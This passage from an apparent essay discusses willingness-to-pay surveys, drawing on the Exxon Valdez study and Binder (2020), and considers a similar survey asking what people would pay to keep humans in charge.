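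Money is an imperfect measure even if every desire counts. Carson and colleagues found that people with higher incomes would pay more, and a rich person can part with $100 more easily than a poor person who wants the programme just as much. People who complained that Exxon should bear the whole cost would pay much less than similar people who didn't, though they may have cared as much about the birds. The amount can also depend on whether people are asked what they would pay to keep something or what compensation they would accept for losing it. Compensation is the natural measure for someone who already has the thing, and it is at least as large as the payment. The researchers asked about payment partly because people find it implausible that they could sell a public good.

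The surveys can still be useful despite these problems. A court that has to set damages, or a government deciding whether to pay for escort ships, may reasonably want to know what the public would give up, whether or not the public would be better off. In *Is Existence Value Appropriate for Regulatory Benefit–Cost Analysis?*, Binder (2020) accepts both cost–benefit analysis and surveys of this kind, but concludes that including existence values makes the analysis less objective and its values harder to compare and less morally relevant.

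An economist could design a similar survey about custody and ask what one-time tax people would pay to keep humans in charge. It would need to include much larger sums than the Exxon Valdez oil-spill survey, in which the highest amount that interviewers mentioned was $250. That is more than 1 percent of income only for someone earning less than $25,000, so most respondents had no chance to agree to a larger share. Only 17 of the 1,043 respondents agreed to pay more than 1 percent, which is therefore weak evidence that most people would pay little to keep humans in charge.

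It would also need to find out why people were willing to pay. Carson and colleagues asked everyone who voted for the escort ships what about the programme made them willing to pay for it. Chen and Ben might vote for the same tax, but Chen would say that she didn't want to live as a ward, while Ben would say that later generations should run their own world. An economist would need such answers to begin to estimate how much of the money reflected a loss to the people who offered it.
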